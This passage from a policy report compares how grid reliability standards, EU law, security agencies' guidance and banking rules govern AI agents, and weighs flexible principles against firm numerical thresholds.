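Grid companies in North America must follow reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States a federal commission approves them. A violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. Most of the standards concern the condition of the grid, whatever tools the company uses to run it. For example, a transmission operator must assess at least every 30 minutes whether the grid could withstand the next failure. If the power flow exceeds a limit that protects against spreading outages,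 the operator has at most 30 minutes to bring it back down. A plan that kept the flow above that limit for longer would break the standard, whether a dispatcher or an AI agent made it.

The standards also require planners to simulate many kinds of failure, including the loss of two components at once. These studies test whether the grid would withstand such failures, but not whether an agent would make good decisions while the grid was under strain.

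NERC also requires companies to staff the main real-time positions in their control rooms with certified operators. Operators become certified by passing an exam and stay certified through further training. An agent can't be certified, so a company can't leave these positions to software. But the standard doesn't specify how much of the work operators must do themselves. A company would still meet the staffing rule if a certified dispatcher approved an agent's plan every five minutes without testing it.

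Companies must report large disturbances, usually by the next business day, and NERC runs a voluntary programme for analysing smaller events. The standards apply to the high-voltage grid and the larger power plants connected to it. Home batteries and local networks are mostly outside them, as are many of the devices in virtual power plants, where agents may first get real authority.

In December 2025, nine security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. They sorted possible uses by level in the Purdue model, a common way to divide an industrial company's computer networks. Levels 0 to 3 run from sensors and motors up to the systems that supervise a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The agencies placed predictive models mainly at the lower levels,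 where they might spot unusual vibration in a turbine, and language models mainly at the business levels, where they might summarise maintenance records.

The agencies wrote that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They also preferred sending data out of the control network to an AI system over giving the system standing access to the network. This advice would rule out the most useful and most dangerous version of the agent that Zhang and colleagues describe, which retrieves the information it needs from isolated systems.

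The advice is less clear about an agent on the business network that proposes the next day's dispatch. Its plan determines how much spare capacity the grid has when a line fails, but its task is economic, so a company could reasonably say that the agent makes no safety decisions.

### Rules that apply to both sectors

Cybersecurity agencies from several countries, including the United States and Australia, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May 2026. They advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, give agents as little access as possible and expand their use gradually. They also advise putting containment and the ability to reverse an agent's actions ahead of efficiency. This is good advice for a bank or a grid operator, but it is voluntary and includes no figures that a manager could use to decide when to expand an agent's use.

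The EU's AI Act is binding and sets strict requirements for AI systems in certain high-risk uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness and acting as a safety component in the supply of electricity. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

The developer of a high-risk system must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit its purpose. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a reliability target, although the developer sets the thresholds. The system must also cope with errors and faults in its surroundings, and its design must help its human overseers guard against automation bias. Developers must report serious incidents, and must do so within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts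 critical infrastructure.

Many agents in this field fall outside these categories. The credit rule covers loans to people but not to companies, and it exempts fraud detection. The list omits payments, trading and the management of a bank's own cash. In energy, a safety component is a part that protects equipment or people, so the rule would cover an agent that decides when to shut down an overheating transformer. It may not cover one that plans dispatch to save money, even if a bad plan could black out a city.

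The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Force | Covers agents? | Maximum failure rate? | Evidence from stress conditions? | Failures to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board's practices | Voluntary | Yes, by name | No; firms set thresholds | Suggested | Sharing encouraged |
| DORA | Law | Yes, as software | No | Resilience tests and simulated attacks | Major incidents |
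| EU algorithmic trading rules | Law | Yes, if they set the terms of orders | No | Twice the recent peak volume | Major incidents, under DORA |
| British rules for critical third parties | Law, for designated suppliers | If part of the supplier's service | No | Severe but plausible disruption | Serious incidents |
| US model risk guidance | Supervisory | No | No | Not for agents | None |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Supervisory | Yes, by name | No | Testing in proportion to risk | Under separate rules |
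| NERC standards | Law | Only through their effect on the grid | No; limits on the state of the grid | Simulated outages | Large disturbances |
| Cybersecurity agencies' guidance | Voluntary | Yes | No | Testing advised | No duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, from December 2027 | In listed uses | No; developers set thresholds | Resilience to errors and faults | Serious incidents |

### The case for flexible principles

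The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and market firms in Europe, Asia and North America, supported the practices in the Board's June draft. But it asked the Board to make clear that they are examples, so that supervisors don't turn them into requirements (GFMA, 2026). This concern is realistic, because a supervisor deciding whether a bank met a vague legal duty to manage its risks may well compare the bank with a published list of good practices.

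Rules written for one technology also become outdated quickly. A requirement to validate every model before use made sense for a formula that a bank changed every few years, but it is hard to apply to an agent that updates its memory every day. GFMA proposes that banks manage AI through their existing risk controls and add to them only where AI creates a new problem. It also argues that using AI in an existing process shouldn't automatically count as an increase in risk.

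GFMA opposes wording that would require human oversight of every use of AI. For low-risk work, it considers automatic alerts, comparison with other models and independent tests more sustainable than manual reviews that add little. The experiments on reviewers partly support this argument, but the argument is weaker for large payments, where a second approval costs little compared with the possible loss.

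International banks have another reason to prefer common principles. GFMA reports that its members already face conflicting rules, even about basic definitions. When a bank has to prove the same thing in several ways, it has fewer people left to look for new risks.

A uniform numerical limit would also be harder for small banks to meet. Suppose a supervisor required evidence that an agent fails at most once in 10 million payments. By the rule of three, a bank would need 30 million payments without a failure. A bank that makes 10 million payments a day could reach that number in three days, while one that makes 1,000 a day would need 82 years.

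Firms can also meet a numerical limit without becoming safer. If an agent makes 100 errors in 100,000 difficult payments, its error rate is one in 1,000. If the bank also gives it 100,000 simple standing orders, which it handles perfectly, the rate halves but the number of errors stays the same.

### The case for firm thresholds

A supervisor can set a limit that accounts for the damage a bank's failure does to others, which the bank may leave out when it sets its own threshold. The limit also puts no bank at a disadvantage, because its rivals have to meet it too.

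Principles are also hard to enforce before something goes wrong. If a supervisor tells a bank to use "appropriate" oversight, the bank can defend almost any arrangement until its agent causes a loss. By contrast, if a grid rule gives a dispatcher 30 minutes to bring a flow below its limit, both the dispatcher and an inspector reading the records a year later know exactly what the rule requires.

The two sides disagree most openly about extreme scenarios. In August, Bailey (2026), who chairs the Financial Stability Board, warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets remain vulnerable to a disorderly fall, and pointed to the risks of the most advanced AI models. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey used the letter to ask financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for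 severe disruptions that hit many firms or a shared technology at once.

GFMA had warned the Board a month earlier against putting too much emphasis on extreme scenarios. Writing about cyberattacks, it argued that banks could neglect basic protections, such as controlling who has access to a system, if they spent their money on complex and untested plans for recovering from a catastrophe. The point is fair for cyberattacks, since attackers often get in through simple weaknesses. It applies less well to an agent's rare failures, because a bank can have good basic protections and still not know how its agent behaves in a financial panic.

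Some existing rules combine the two approaches. The American rule that Knight Capital broke requires brokers to set credit or capital limits in advance and to have automatic controls that block orders beyond them. Each broker chooses its own limits, but it must have them and can't rely on someone watching a screen to enforce them. Supervisors could similarly require a cap on how much an agent can move in an hour, enforced by a separate program. An inspector could test such a cap in an afternoon, whereas a claimed failure rate of one in 10 million might take years to check.

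Supervisors would still need the skills to examine what firms tell them. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is working with authorities in Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia on Project Noor, a prototype that would help supervisors inspect banks' AI models for themselves. The Financial Stability Board describes it as a way to check how transparent and robust a model is. It should help more with models that make one kind of decision, such as credit scoring, than with agents, whose behaviour also depends on their tools and memory.

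### Which rules counter the pressure to delegate?

GFMA writes that banks may lack the bargaining power to get the contract terms they need from AI suppliers, and often can't get enough information to judge the risks. It names the British rules for critical third parties, which let supervisors oversee such suppliers directly, as one way to improve this, and notes that supervisors in other countries often have no such authority. When supervisors can question a supplier themselves, a small bank no longer has to choose between trusting the supplier and going without its product.

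GFMA also wants authorities to treat dependence on a few suppliers as a risk to the whole financial system, rather than make each bank responsible for managing it. The request is reasonable because no bank can reduce this dependence much by itself. But if banks no longer had to account for it, they would lose one reason to limit their use of AI.

DORA's exit plans are meant to reduce a bank's dependence on a supplier, but GFMA says banks may find it hard to replace an AI system in practice. Each large supplier has its own safety controls and its own way of recording what a model does, so a bank that builds safeguards around one supplier's model has to rebuild many of them to switch. Spending on safety can therefore make a bank more dependent on its supplier. Common formats for these controls and records, which GFMA also supports, would make switching easier.

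Reporting rules reveal hidden harm, but only after it has happened. They would help more if they also covered near misses and required companies to describe failures in a standard way. GFMA asks for clearer categories of AI failure, such as planted instructions or drift in a model's performance, and for a single reporting format so that banks don't have to describe the same incident several times. If supervisors received standardized reports of near misses from many banks, they could notice that the same model had almost failed at several of them. New York has taken a first step by ordering utilities to list their uses of AI, though such a list doesn't include failures.

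In North America, NERC's certification and training rules slow the loss of skilled staff. A grid company must keep qualified people in its control room even if an agent does most of the work, and many companies must train them for emergencies on a simulator. None of the financial rules discussed here sets a minimum number of staff who can still do an agent's work by hand, so a bank can plan to return to manual work without keeping enough people to do it.

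Under liability law, victims bear much of the damage themselves. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new directive that treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects. Under it, people can claim for injury, damage to their property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, and companies can't claim at all. If an agent sends a company's money to the wrong account, the company has to rely on its contracts and other laws.

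These rules affect competitive pressure less than the other pressures to delegate. A bank that waits for better evidence may still lose customers to a rival that follows the same voluntary practices less strictly. The AI Act will limit this risk for loans to individuals once its high-risk rules apply, because every lender in the EU will have to meet them. For payments, trading and business loans, each bank will still decide how much evidence is enough.
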